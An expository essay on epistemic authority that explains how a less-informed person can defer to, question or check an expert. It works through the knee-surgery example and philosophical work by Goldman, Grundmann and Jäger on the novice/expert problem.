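# How the knowledge gap between an authority and its subject bears on deference and dialogue

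## Authority, deference and the knowledge gap

People often have to decide how much to trust the judgement of someone who knows more than they do. Clients face this problem with lawyers, pupils with teachers, and governments with their scientific advisers. The problem belongs mainly to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rely on one another for knowledge, but political philosophers, economists and psychologists have also studied versions of it.

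A surgeon examines a woman with a painful knee, looks at her X-rays and recommends replacing the joint. The surgeon has seen hundreds of such knees, far more than the patient has. The surgeon is an *epistemic authority* on whether the operation would help, meaning a person or body whose substantially better position on a question gives others reason to attach special weight to its view. The patient is the *subject*, the less informed party, who must decide how to respond. The *knowledge gap* is the difference between them in information, skill or both, on this question and at this time.

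She could adopt the surgeon's judgement because it is the surgeon's, without settling the question for herself, which is *deference*. Or she could ask why he prefers surgery to physiotherapy, mention that the knee hurts less since she changed jobs, and expect a reply. This is *dialogue*, an exchange in which the subject can ask for reasons, offer its own and get an answer to them. She can also do both, questioning him first and then deferring on whatever she could not follow. Some philosophers use "deference" more loosely, to mean giving an expert's word substantial weight alongside everything else. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, contrasts that modest position with a strong view on which people without expertise should set their own judgement aside entirely. Philosophers call this preemption, because the expert's judgement replaces the person's own reasons.

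Deference can happen even where dialogue would have been easy. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, recalls seeing a dermatologist about scales spreading over his arms. He mentioned that he had recently bought a foam mattress. The doctor said "Perhaps" and prescribed an ointment. A week later the scales had reached his neck, and he raised the mattress again. "Forget about the mattress," the doctor replied, and Popowicz dropped the idea. He had a hypothesis and some evidence for it, and the specialist could probably have explained in a sentence or two what was wrong with it. The doctor may have been right, but Popowicz could not tell from the answer he got.

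### Authority over belief and authority over action

The dermatologist's remark sounds like an order, but it is about what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor's diagnosis as the example of a judgement that gives other people a reason for belief. A *practical authority* is a person or body entitled to direct what others do, and its directives give them reasons for action. If a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, a driver's reason for keeping to it does not depend on agreeing that 55 is the right number. Philosophers call this reason content-independent because it comes from who set the limit.

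A driver can obey a speed limit she thinks foolish, but a patient cannot believe a surgeon while thinking him mistaken. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, credits this contrast to the philosopher Benjamin McMyler, on whose account obeying a practical authority does not require trusting it to command the right action, but believing an epistemic authority requires trusting it to say what is true.

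One person can hold both kinds of authority, and sometimes their knowledge is the reason they have the power to give orders. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has this power because she knows more than others about fires and rescues. In *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014), a physician draws on medical knowledge to advise a patient on medication, but can revoke an elderly patient's driving licence only because of an official standing. The paper also uses the logician Joseph Bocheński's example of a professor, who teaches students the subject and whose laboratory procedures they must follow.

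A person who mistakes an expert's opinion for an official ruling may feel that it would be improper to ask questions, because rulings normally seem less open to challenge than opinions do. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton used this confusion to explain why appeals to authority so often mislead. The knee patient may decline the surgeon's recommendation, which is an opinion, but if she hears it as an instruction, asking why will feel like disobedience. People can also make the reverse mistake, when a commander or manager who knows little about a matter relies on rank to get a factual claim accepted. A right to give orders is no evidence that the holder's statements are true. It is a separate question whether an authority owes its subjects reasons however wide the knowledge gap, as a "dialogic" authority does and a "deference" authority does not.

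### Experts and authorities

Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, gives two examples of epistemic authorities who are not experts. A grandmother called Loren has a vague and basic grasp of zoology, and her grandson has none, so she can help him understand how fish breathe. Croce's friend Yaos passes on to him what she has just learned in an introductory Portuguese course. Neither woman knows more about her subject than most people do, but each is an authority for one particular listener.

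The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose account dominates the literature, defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. Being an authority for someone, by contrast, is a relation between two parties, and a person can lose that status without changing. Loren will stop being her grandson's authority on fish once he has taken a good biology course, even if she forgets nothing.

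On some definitions of authority, someone can be an expert without being an authority. Croce describes a chemist, Shyler, who makes discoveries but works alone and has no ability to help beginners. Her discoveries surely make her an expert. On the fullest of Jäger's definitions, however, an authority must be able and prepared to help the subject reach its goals, and Shyler is neither. In *Experts*, Grundmann ties the two notions more closely, holding that identifying someone as an expert is enough to justify treating that person as an authority. Much depends on what the layperson wants. Someone who only wants to know whether a compound is stable can take the answer from Shyler's published work without meeting her, but someone who wants to understand why it is stable will get very little from her.

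Jäger and Croce also disagree about whether an authority has to be good in absolute terms or merely better than the subject. Jäger requires no general threshold of accuracy. Croce assumes a minimum, lower than the one for experts, to stop a reckless person from counting as an authority for someone even more reckless. Grundmann remarks, about experts, that a person can be more competent than an extremely incompetent majority and still be wrong more often than right. This supports Croce, because on yes-or-no questions such a person's word is worse than a coin toss, and it is hard to see why anybody should lean towards it.

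### How far ahead an authority has to be

Under Jäger's definition, a person A is a recognised epistemic authority for a subject S in a domain D, at a time t and relative to an epistemic good G, if and only if S truly believes that A is in a substantially advanced position in D, compared with S, for acquiring G at t. An epistemic good is something people seek through inquiry, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding.

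Loren's case shows why the definition has to mention the subject. The domain matters because knowing more than someone about one question does not mean knowing more about related questions. In an example from Worsnip, an epidemiologist has special knowledge of how a virus spreads but none of how to balance the risk of infection against the harm of isolation. Likewise, the surgeon can estimate how often knee replacements fail, but has no comparable advantage in judging how much risk the patient should accept for the chance to walk in the hills again.

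Authority can be lost over time. Jäger writes that if a doctor who used to give sound advice tells a patient to take 4000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. An expert can also fall behind as a field advances. Eder and Brössel write in *Experts* that Newton's achievements made him an expert in his own time but might not be enough when compared with those of today's experts.

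The case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan shows how the reason to defer depends on what a person wants to know. He found correct solutions to difficult problems without having proofs of them, and Grundmann concludes that he was extremely reliable but did not understand why his results held. People who wanted to know whether a formula was true had good reason to defer to him, but to learn why it was true they needed a proof from somewhere else. Eder and Brössel doubt this reading, because accounts of Ramanujan at Cambridge suggest to them that he had the kind of grasp that understanding requires. Even if they are right about him, true answers and understanding can come from different people. Jäger, for example, describes a Socratic authority who helps others understand a question by working on their reasons, and who may not have the answer.

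The word "substantially" in the definition sets a minimum gap between the parties. Jäger says we would not normally call A an authority for S if A answers 80% of questions correctly and S answers 78%. A's claim is weak because, if the questions are yes-or-no and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 33 questions in every 100, and A will be right in only 53% of those disagreements. S would avoid two errors in a hundred questions by always siding with A. Jäger gives no figure for the minimum gap and lets it vary with the domain, the goals and the stakes. This seems sensible, since two errors in a hundred matter far more in a laboratory that examines biopsies than in a pub quiz.

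Jäger's other limit is that the gap can be too great. Experts rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that beginners typically don't understand, and this can stop the subject from benefiting from the authority at all. The subject becomes less able to use the authority's superior knowledge, though how much less again depends on the goal. A patient who has picked a competent surgeon can benefit from a bare "yes, have the operation" across almost any gap, but she may not understand an explanation. Croce observes that the expert may fail to notice what the listener finds obscure, or may pitch the answer too high, or too low to meet the listener's need. Some experts are much better at explaining than others, so two surgeons who are equally far ahead of a patient may differ greatly in how useful they are to her.

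### Information and skill

The knowledge gap has two components that behave differently. The *information gap* comes from the authority having more evidence, and the *skill gap* comes from the authority being better at judging evidence. Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a domain than most people, has better skills for reasoning from that evidence, and is sufficiently competent as a result. Popowicz likewise lists access to evidence and the skill to work with it as separate conditions of authority.

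Some knowledge gaps are purely gaps in information, as when a friend telephones from another part of the world and says that the sun is shining there. Jäger calls this a "purely positional advantage", because the friend is no better at recognising sunshine and just happens to be in the right place. Other gaps are purely gaps in skill. In Worsnip's example, laypeople look up climate data and try to work out for themselves whether human activity contributes to climate change. They have the data but lack the training to interpret them. In the surgeon's office, the patient may face both gaps, since she has not seen her X-ray until he shows it to her, and even then she cannot read it.

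The telephone call closes the information gap about the weather at once, but telling does much less to close a skill gap, as Grundmann's story of Max shows. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers any question he asks. Max therefore acquires many mathematical beliefs, nearly all of them true, but he still cannot prove anything. Grundmann uses the case to argue that expertise requires more than true beliefs or even knowledge. The case also shows that it can be reasonable to defer to someone who cannot sustain a dialogue about the subject. A third person could safely adopt Max's answers as long as Andrew keeps supplying them, but Max could not respond to an objection without asking Andrew first.

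Worsnip distinguishes being less competent than an expert from being incompetent to assess the evidence at all, a difference that the size of a skill gap does not capture. A junior doctor may be far less skilled than a leading specialist and still have a useful opinion about an X-ray, while two laypeople may be equally skilled and neither have a useful opinion. Worsnip argues that below some threshold of competence, adding one's own judgement to the expert's is likely only to distort the result.

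The authority can be ahead on one component and the subject on the other. The dermatologist was better at judging skin conditions, but Popowicz knew what he had been sleeping on. The knee patient knows when the pain comes and what she has given up because of it, and the surgeon learns these things only if she tells him. If the subject defers too early, the authority may therefore judge on less evidence than the two of them have together.

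### The gap as the subject sees it

Subjects can respond only to the knowledge gap they believe exists, which may differ from the actual one. Jäger therefore distinguishes between a person who the subject merely believes knows far more, a *de facto* authority, who does know far more whether or not the subject realises it, and a recognised authority, who the subject correctly believes knows far more. Grundmann mentions both charlatans, who are wrongly believed to know far more, and unrecognised geniuses, who do know far more but lack the reputation.

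Believed and real leads in knowledge also follow different logical rules. Two people can each believe the other to be far ahead on the same question, but they cannot both be right. A real lead carries over along a chain of people, but recognition does not. Suppose the surgeon relies on a radiologist who reads X-rays far better than he does. The radiologist is then even further ahead of the patient than the surgeon is, but the patient does not recognise the radiologist as an authority if she has never heard of him.

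Psychologists have found that changing the perceived knowledge gap is enough to change how people treat experts. According to *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, non-experts tend to confuse knowing who understands a subject with understanding it themselves. Because economists understand international trade, people feel that they at least partly understand it too, and so think an economist has little to offer them. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion*, reports that the research comprised five studies and that participants made to feel ignorant became more receptive to expert opinion relative to public opinion. The real gap had presumably stayed much the same, since feeling ignorant does not reduce what anyone knows about trade. Greater receptiveness is an improvement only if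 the experts deserve it, which people cannot judge from feeling ignorant.

The patient with the painful knee has three questions to answer. How much can she judge about the surgeon's reasons, or about the surgeon himself, without a surgeon's training? If she can judge almost nothing, what should she do with his recommendation? And what would change if the knowledge gap between them were much wider or much narrower?

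## What a subject can check without the authority's expertise

The patient with the painful knee can check some of what the surgeon tells her. She can go upstairs to see whether the hospital has a physiotherapy clinic there, as he says, but she cannot read the X-ray to confirm that the cartilage on the inner side of her knee has worn away. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls the claim about the cartilage *esoteric*, meaning that it belongs to the field of expertise and that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. The claim about the clinic is *exoteric*, because it lies outside the field and she can check it herself. Goldman presumes that esoteric claims make up a large part of any expert's argument, which is why he thinks it is so hard for a layperson to accept a conclusion from the argument alone.

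Goldman calls an esoteric claim semantically esoteric when the subject does not understand it, as when a surgeon writes "medial compartment, grade four" in a patient's notes. Other claims are only epistemically esoteric, which means that the subject understands them but cannot assess them, as when the surgeon tells the patient, "The cartilage has worn away." A surgeon who avoids jargon helps the patient, because she can repeat what he said to another doctor or notice if he contradicts himself the following week. Plain language may also make her feel better able to read the X-ray, although she is not.

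### Following the argument

To accept the surgeon's conclusion on the strength of his argument, the patient would need what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*. She would have to be justified in believing his premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion, in which case she would no longer be deferring to him.

Goldman agrees with the philosopher John Hardwig that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons. He says they don't have some or all of the premises and are in a worse position to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. They also don't know most of the *defeaters*, the considerations that would undermine the argument, or the experts' replies to them. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a simple example of a defeater. Fred sees some widgets that look red and believes they are red, until a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red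 light is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but their appearance no longer supports his belief.

In the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, people have all the premises and most still go wrong. A car stands behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1. The host opens door 3, which has no car behind it, and offers her the chance to switch to door 2. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, because her first choice is right one time in three and the host does not change that by opening a losing door. Yet most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and Grundmann cites research in which 85% of people, on average, did not switch. They know everything about the game that a mathematician knows, but they cannot see what the premises support.

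Someone who checks this argument line by line will probably miss a possible defeater, because the argument leaves out an assumption it depends on, which is that the host knows where the car is and always avoids it. Suppose instead that he opens one of the other two doors at random and there happens to be no car behind it. A random host always reveals an empty door when the player's first choice was right, which happens in 1/3 of all games. When her first choice was wrong, he reveals an empty door only half the time, which also comes to 1/3 of all games. The two closed doors are then equally likely to hide the car, so switching gains her nothing.

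For the same reason, the ability to spot defeaters is usually the first thing a subject loses as the knowledge gap widens. An orthopaedic surgeon from another hospital would know that knee pain sometimes comes from the hip, and would ask whether anyone had examined the hip. A dentist might follow every step of the case for surgery but never think of the hip. A patient with no medical training understands the statement that joints like hers rarely improve with exercise, but cannot judge how strongly it supports operating. Someone who doesn't know what cartilage is, an "ignoramus" in Goldman's terminology, cannot understand the premises at all.

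Small differences in skill also compound over a long argument. Suppose a specialist judges each step of a ten-step argument correctly 99% of the time and a junior doctor does so 90% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. The specialist will judge all ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, and the junior doctor about 35%. A person can therefore be good at checking any one step and still be a poor judge of the whole argument.

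A subject with plenty of skill can also lack premises because the authority doesn't share them. Jäger retells a story from the logician Bocheński's days as a trainee pilot. Bocheński had worked out that on a long flight he should pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by way of C and D. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off without answering. Bocheński could plan a route himself, so he might have been able to judge the instructor's reasons if he had heard them.

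### Mistakes that anyone can see

A subject who cannot judge an argument may still be able to see that its conclusion is wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones and used a long sum to show that a mistake can be one without being the other. Suppose an accountant adds up thirty invoices, of which twenty-nine are for whole numbers of pounds and one ends in 50 pence. The client can see without adding anything that a total of £48,210 must be wrong, though the mistake may be only 50 pence. If the right total is £48,210.50 and the accountant reports £51,210.50, the mistake is £3,000, but the client will probably miss it unless he adds up the invoices himself.

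The distinction matters for anyone who wants to defer to an authority but keep some protection against its errors. The client can reject totals that are clearly wrong without repeating the accountant's work. To reject all totals that are very wrong, he would have to repeat most of that work, and then he would have little reason to employ an accountant.

Some mistakes are so large that people can spot them without expertise. In Grundmann's example, five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them, Paul, works out in his head that each owes €450. The others can tell he is wrong without working out the correct share, €48.40, because one person's share cannot be larger than the whole bill. If Paul had said €52, his answer would have passed this check, and they would have had to do the division to find the mistake. Checks like this can rule out an answer but do little to confirm one.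 The accountant's total, for example, may correctly end in 50 pence even if all its other digits are wrong.

### Answers that become easy to check

An esoteric claim can become exoteric with time. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, ordinary people could only have guessed whether this was true. On that day, anybody in the streets of Santa Fe will know the answer without needing the astronomy behind the prediction. He concludes that a claim is esoteric only relative to a particular position, which can change.

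Grundmann points out that an astronomer is far better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing it once it is in the night sky. On his view, her expertise covers only what she can find out by her special methods. Jäger objects to a version of this idea that Grundmann developed with Jan Constantin, in which a claim is no longer within the astronomer's authority once laypeople can test it as well as she can. It seems to follow that laypeople take away her authority by confirming her prediction, which Jäger finds odd. The result is less odd if she loses authority only on that one claim, since laypeople who don't need to ask her whether the comet is visible tonight still have good reason to ask her when it will come back.

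A more everyday check is to see whether a repair works. Goldman points out that a person who doesn't know how to fix a broken air-conditioning system can still watch someone apply a remedy and see whether the system starts working again. He adds that it should recover faster than untreated systems. This condition matters more for bodies than for machines, because a sore knee may get better by itself and an air conditioner seldom does. If the patient's knee feels better six months after the operation, she doesn't know that the operation was the cause. A record of successful operations would also give her some evidence about the surgeon, but it wouldn't explain his reasons.

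Waiting for the answer is often impractical because people have to act before it arrives. The patient can find out whether the operation helps only by having it. No such decision depends on the eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, but almost no one who read Goldman's paper when it came out will live to see it.

A subject can check the answers to some questions right away, because checking them takes much less work than finding them. Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide it by each prime number in turn, which fails for 22 primes before 83 works. If a mathematician gives her the numbers 83 and 97, she only has to multiply them, which takes seconds with a calculator. She doesn't need to trust the mathematician, and she could confirm the answer in the same way if it came from a stranger or from a charlatan who had guessed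 it.

This advantage depends on the kind of claim. The next odd number, 8,053, is prime, so a mathematician who says that it cannot be split has no pair of factors to show. The obvious way to check is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89, since any number that can be split has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Claims that something exists are often easier to check than claims that nothing of the kind exists, because a single example can settle them. A patient can feel the lump that a doctor has found, but she cannot confirm by feel that there are no others. For some of the harder claims, computer scientists have devised interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover.

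Sometimes a subject who cannot follow an authority's reasoning can, with patience, test the conclusion herself. Grundmann mentions that mathematicians have simulated the Monty Hall game as well as proving the result, and a sceptic can simulate it too, with three playing cards and a friend as host. If she switches in each of a hundred games, she should win about 67 if the mathematicians are right, or about 50 if the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. She needs to be able to count, and the host must follow the rules.

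### Checks from outside the field

Grundmann thinks that laypeople should set aside their own reasoning within an expert's field but can still use three kinds of evidence from outside it. They can look for errors in logic or the use of concepts, conflicts with what other disciplines have established, and disagreement among authorities.

A reader who knows no biology can reject a biologist's theory as false if it contains an obvious contradiction, though she won't know which part is wrong. She also has to be right about the logic. In another of Grundmann's cases, a student in an introductory logic course is sure that an argument is invalid, but his instructor, too rushed to explain, tells him it is valid. Grundmann thinks the student should accept the instructor's verdict. A beginner who finds a contradiction in an expert's book should likewise consider whether he has misread it, especially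 in fields that give ordinary words a technical meaning.

Grundmann illustrates the use of other disciplines with a weather forecaster who predicts that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland. A strong tornado can lift objects and drop them elsewhere, so meteorology may not rule this out. But a layperson can reflect that no wind would pick up potatoes and nothing else, and that potatoes grow underground, where wind does not easily reach them. Steffen Koch objects that a first-rate meteorologist probably also knows more physics than a layperson. Grundmann replies that the layperson can then go by what physicists think. This is a reasonable answer, but the layperson is then relying on other authorities instead of checking the claim against her own knowledge of physics. Unless she has some training in a neighbouring field, the second check mostly turns into the third, which is to consult other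 authorities.

A subject can use other authorities' views as evidence even without asking them. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. Grundmann adds that agreement among laypeople can outweigh an expert's opinion. In his example, 1,000 people who are only slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic all independently get the same answer, and an expert who is right 90% of the time gets a different one.

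The arithmetic supports him. On a yes-or-no question, 55 people who are each right 51% of the time would outweigh the expert if they all agreed and had worked independently. But 55 people so close to guessing would almost never all agree by chance, so anyone who finds them in agreement should suspect that they copied from one another or shared a misconception. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, as a sum does, because people who make separate mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number.

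When authorities disagree, the subject learns that at least one of them is mistaken. To work out which, she needs evidence about the authorities themselves.

### Questions that allow no check

Grundmann examines eight bizarre expert claims and finds that evidence from outside the field is enough to reject most of them. Two claims can no longer be rejected this way if he changes the story so that the people who hear them live in a community cut off from the rest of the world, and never learn that other doctors and moral teachers disagree. These are the doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills and a trusted pastor's teaching that women are morally inferior to men. Jäger likewise points out that all three outside checks can fail at once, since a bad authority may avoid logical mistakes, face no rivals and say nothing that conflicts with another discipline. Philosophers disagree about what people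 in an isolated community should believe, as part of a wider debate about outrageous expert claims.

Even there, the doctor's claim is easier to check than the pastor's. Anyone who tried to follow the doctor's advice would soon have evidence against it. The pastor's claim is a moral one, and no later observation can settle it the way one settles a question about an eclipse. People without access to other views therefore have only their own moral judgement to set against his.

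Many ordinary questions are also hard to check, even for people who don't live in isolation. If the knee patient has the operation, she will never see what six months of physiotherapy would have done for the same knee. If the surgeon tells her that the operation fails in 5% of cases like hers, either outcome will be compatible with what he said. Testing the figure would take the records of hundreds of patients, and she sees only one case. A claim about a single person's risk, or about what would have happened otherwise, can be badly wrong without looking wrong to the person it concerns. If every doctor she asks gives her the same figure, she has more testimony but still can't check it herself.

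### Right answers without understanding

A subject can confirm an answer without understanding why it is right. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051 knows that the mathematician was correct, but not how anyone could have found the two numbers quickly. One way is to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who sees this can also split 9,991, which is 100² − 3², into 97 and 103, while someone who has only done the multiplication will have to ask again. Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of the systematic connections among the parts of a complex whole, which the multiplication does not provide.

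Grundmann treats understanding as a further goal, which a layperson can pursue after she has accepted the expert's answer. On his view, she can then practise reasoning towards what she already believes, much as a student uses the answers at the back of a textbook, and if her own reasoning regularly leads her to the expert's answers, she has become an expert herself. But people can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A player in the Monty Hall game might always switch doors because she believes that changing her mind brings luck. Against a host who knows where the car is, she will win two games in three and feel that she has understood the game. If the host starts opening doors at random, she won't realise that switching no longer gives her an advantage.

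Likewise, if the patient's operation goes well, she will know that her knee has stopped hurting. But if the other knee starts to hurt, she will be no better able to judge whether it needs the same operation.

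## Judging the source when the reasons are out of reach

Suppose the patient with the painful knee asks a second surgeon, who advises her not to have the operation. She can't read the X-ray, so she can't tell from the evidence which surgeon is right. But she may be able to find out which is more likely to be right. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*, the problem of how someone without expertise can justifiably decide which apparent expert to trust.

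In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Another doctor could do it by comparing the supposed doctor's opinions with his own, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. The patient has no opinions about cartilage to compare, and Hardwig concluded that her trust in any surgeon must be blind. Goldman disagrees and compares her to a juror who has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

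Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: how they perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### How the experts argue

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate she can't follow. Suppose the first surgeon has an objection to everything the second one says, while the second never manages to answer the first. The patient can't tell whether the objections are sound, but she can infer that the first surgeon probably knows more, since that would explain why he always has a reply, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this *indirect argumentative justification*. She can reason this way without medical training because she is assessing the surgeons rather than the knee.

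The weak point is the inference from performance to knowledge, because a good performance may have other explanations. Goldman concedes that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. To use this evidence well, the patient would have to know how much each surgeon has practiced arguing in front of laypeople.

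Grundmann describes a German television debate from January 2019 in which the better performer was probably wrong. Two professors argued about whether low concentrations of nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, harm people's health. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist who ran a hospital, had argued, in terms anyone could follow, that regular smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within months if the danger were real. His opponent, the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, awkwardly recited numbers and referred to countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared Wichmann's view. Viewers could have looked up both men's research careers on Wikipedia. Grundmann doubts that debating performance deserves substantial weight.

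A more modest test is to check only whether people reply to objections. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who rejects evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. If the person who rejects evolution had replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed the test. The test can expose people who ignore objections, but anyone can pass it by saying something relevant.

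Manner can also be a clue. Skipper, in *The Humility Heuristic*, suggests that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. But a charlatan can learn to admit ignorance about matters that don't affect the sale. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, warns that people can fake humility, honesty and transparency to manipulate the public.

### When agreement counts

The patient could also consult more surgeons and go with the majority. How much weight she should give each new opinion depends on how the surgeon reached it.

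Suppose she starts out thinking the operation is as likely to help as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. The first surgeon says it will help, and surgeons like him say this four times as often when it is true as when it is false. Her odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If a second surgeon, just as reliable, examines her independently and agrees, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second surgeon signs whatever the first one recommends, he would have agreed whether or not the operation was going to help. His agreement therefore leaves her at 80%, and so would the agreement of any number of surgeons like him.

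Goldman states the condition formally. Let H be the claim and let X and Y be two experts. If a novice already knows that X believes H, learning that Y believes it too gives her further evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The left side divided by the right side is the number by which Y's agreement multiplies the odds. For the surgeon who signs everything, both sides equal 1. Y doesn't have to be so loyal for his agreement to be worthless. If he goes along with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, both sides equal 0.4 and the odds still don't change. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X.

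Experts can also be partly independent. A second surgeon might read the first one's reasoning and look for mistakes. If he would agree with 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of incorrect ones, his agreement would multiply the odds that the recommendation is correct by 1.5 and raise the patient's confidence in it from 80% to about 86%.

A majority can therefore have the weaker case. Suppose a leader and ten devoted followers support a claim, and two experts who work independently reject it. If the leader and the two experts are equally reliable, with the same four-to-one ratio as before, the odds on the claim are 4 to 16, which is a probability of 20%. Goldman says that even if scientific creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he assumes they depend more on their opinion leaders.

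To use agreement as evidence, then, a subject has to know something about how the experts came to agree. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice with no evidence about whether the experts are independent may assume that they are. Goldman thinks this is too generous, since people in the same field have very often learned from the same person. Two surgeons who trained under one teacher may share his mistakes even if they have never met. To fake a consensus, someone only needs to recruit more people to repeat the same opinion.

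In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's claim that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. People who repeat her forecasts may know nothing about the weather but know that she is usually right. If so, they are good judges of forecasters, and their reliance on her is a reason to believe her.

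This seems right, but only if the subject is unsure about the person the others follow. The 80% above was based on the patient already knowing how reliable the first surgeon was. Suppose instead that she thinks he is equally likely to be a competent surgeon, who is right 80% of the time, or a bad one, who does no better than a coin toss. For her, his recommendation makes it only 65% likely that the operation will help. She then learns that an experienced nurse always goes along with him. If the nurse would do this for nine in ten competent surgeons but only three in ten bad ones, the patient should now think it 75% likely that he is competent and 72.5% likely that the operation will help.

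The nurse has no opinion of her own about the knee, but her agreement is still evidence. It also satisfies Goldman's inequality, provided the probabilities are the patient's own, because a surgeon who turns out to be right is more likely to be a competent one whom the nurse follows. Coady is therefore right that blind followers can provide evidence, but they do so by vouching for their leader. Their agreement adds nothing if the subject already knows how reliable the leader is, or if they would have followed anyone. Coady offers only a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

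### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiners consider fundamental. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of expertise for a subject who has no reason to trust the examiners, since astrologers can also train and certify one another. Even genuine credentials can be out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he began to deny that AIDS is a viral infection.

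People can make themselves look like experts without forging degrees. Levy notes that the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science have created their own institutions and prizes, and have found allies with excellent conventional credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A layperson who compares the two sides' titles may find little difference.

Conflicts of interest are often easier to discover. Goldman cites work by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but it is large enough to be a good reason to check who funded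 a study.

The subject also needs to know the authority's interests. A surgeon may earn more if the patient has the operation, and a physiotherapist may earn more if the patient doesn't. Levy points out that climate scientists need grants and care about prestige, so their opponents can accuse them of bias in turn, and a novice will struggle to judge which pressures distort opinion more. Funders can also make their influence hard to see, as the tobacco industry did by paying for research on real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because then the other experts a novice might consult are biased too.

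Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice may be able to see later whether a prediction came true, as with an eclipse. Someone who is repeatedly right about things ordinary people couldn't have known presumably has some special knowledge. Novices who have tested a few experts this way can then extend their trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

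In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte simulated how a community might learn in this way. They used a large set of people's probability judgements, and their simulated agents gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The agents came to defer to the better performers without being told who the experts were, and they learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

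Outside a simulation, people often don't find out who performed better. A juror can't collect the past results of two expert witnesses, and Grundmann notes that fields such as history and philosophy make few checkable predictions. Some successes also prove less than they seem to. In Levy's example, a driver whose new brake pads work well has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

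A track record can mislead even if every success in it is real. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right and can advertise a perfect record. Goldman replies that many questions, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, have far too many possible answers for guessing to produce such a record. Experts can also improve their records by choosing which cases to take. A surgeon who turns away difficult patients will have better results than an equally good colleague who accepts them, and a patient needs to know this to compare the two fairly.

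### Authority on a particular question

Most of this evidence is about the expert as a person, but the patient wants to know about one recommendation. Keren (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* that expertise covers a whole field, whereas authority on a particular question also depends on how well founded the expert's belief about that question is.

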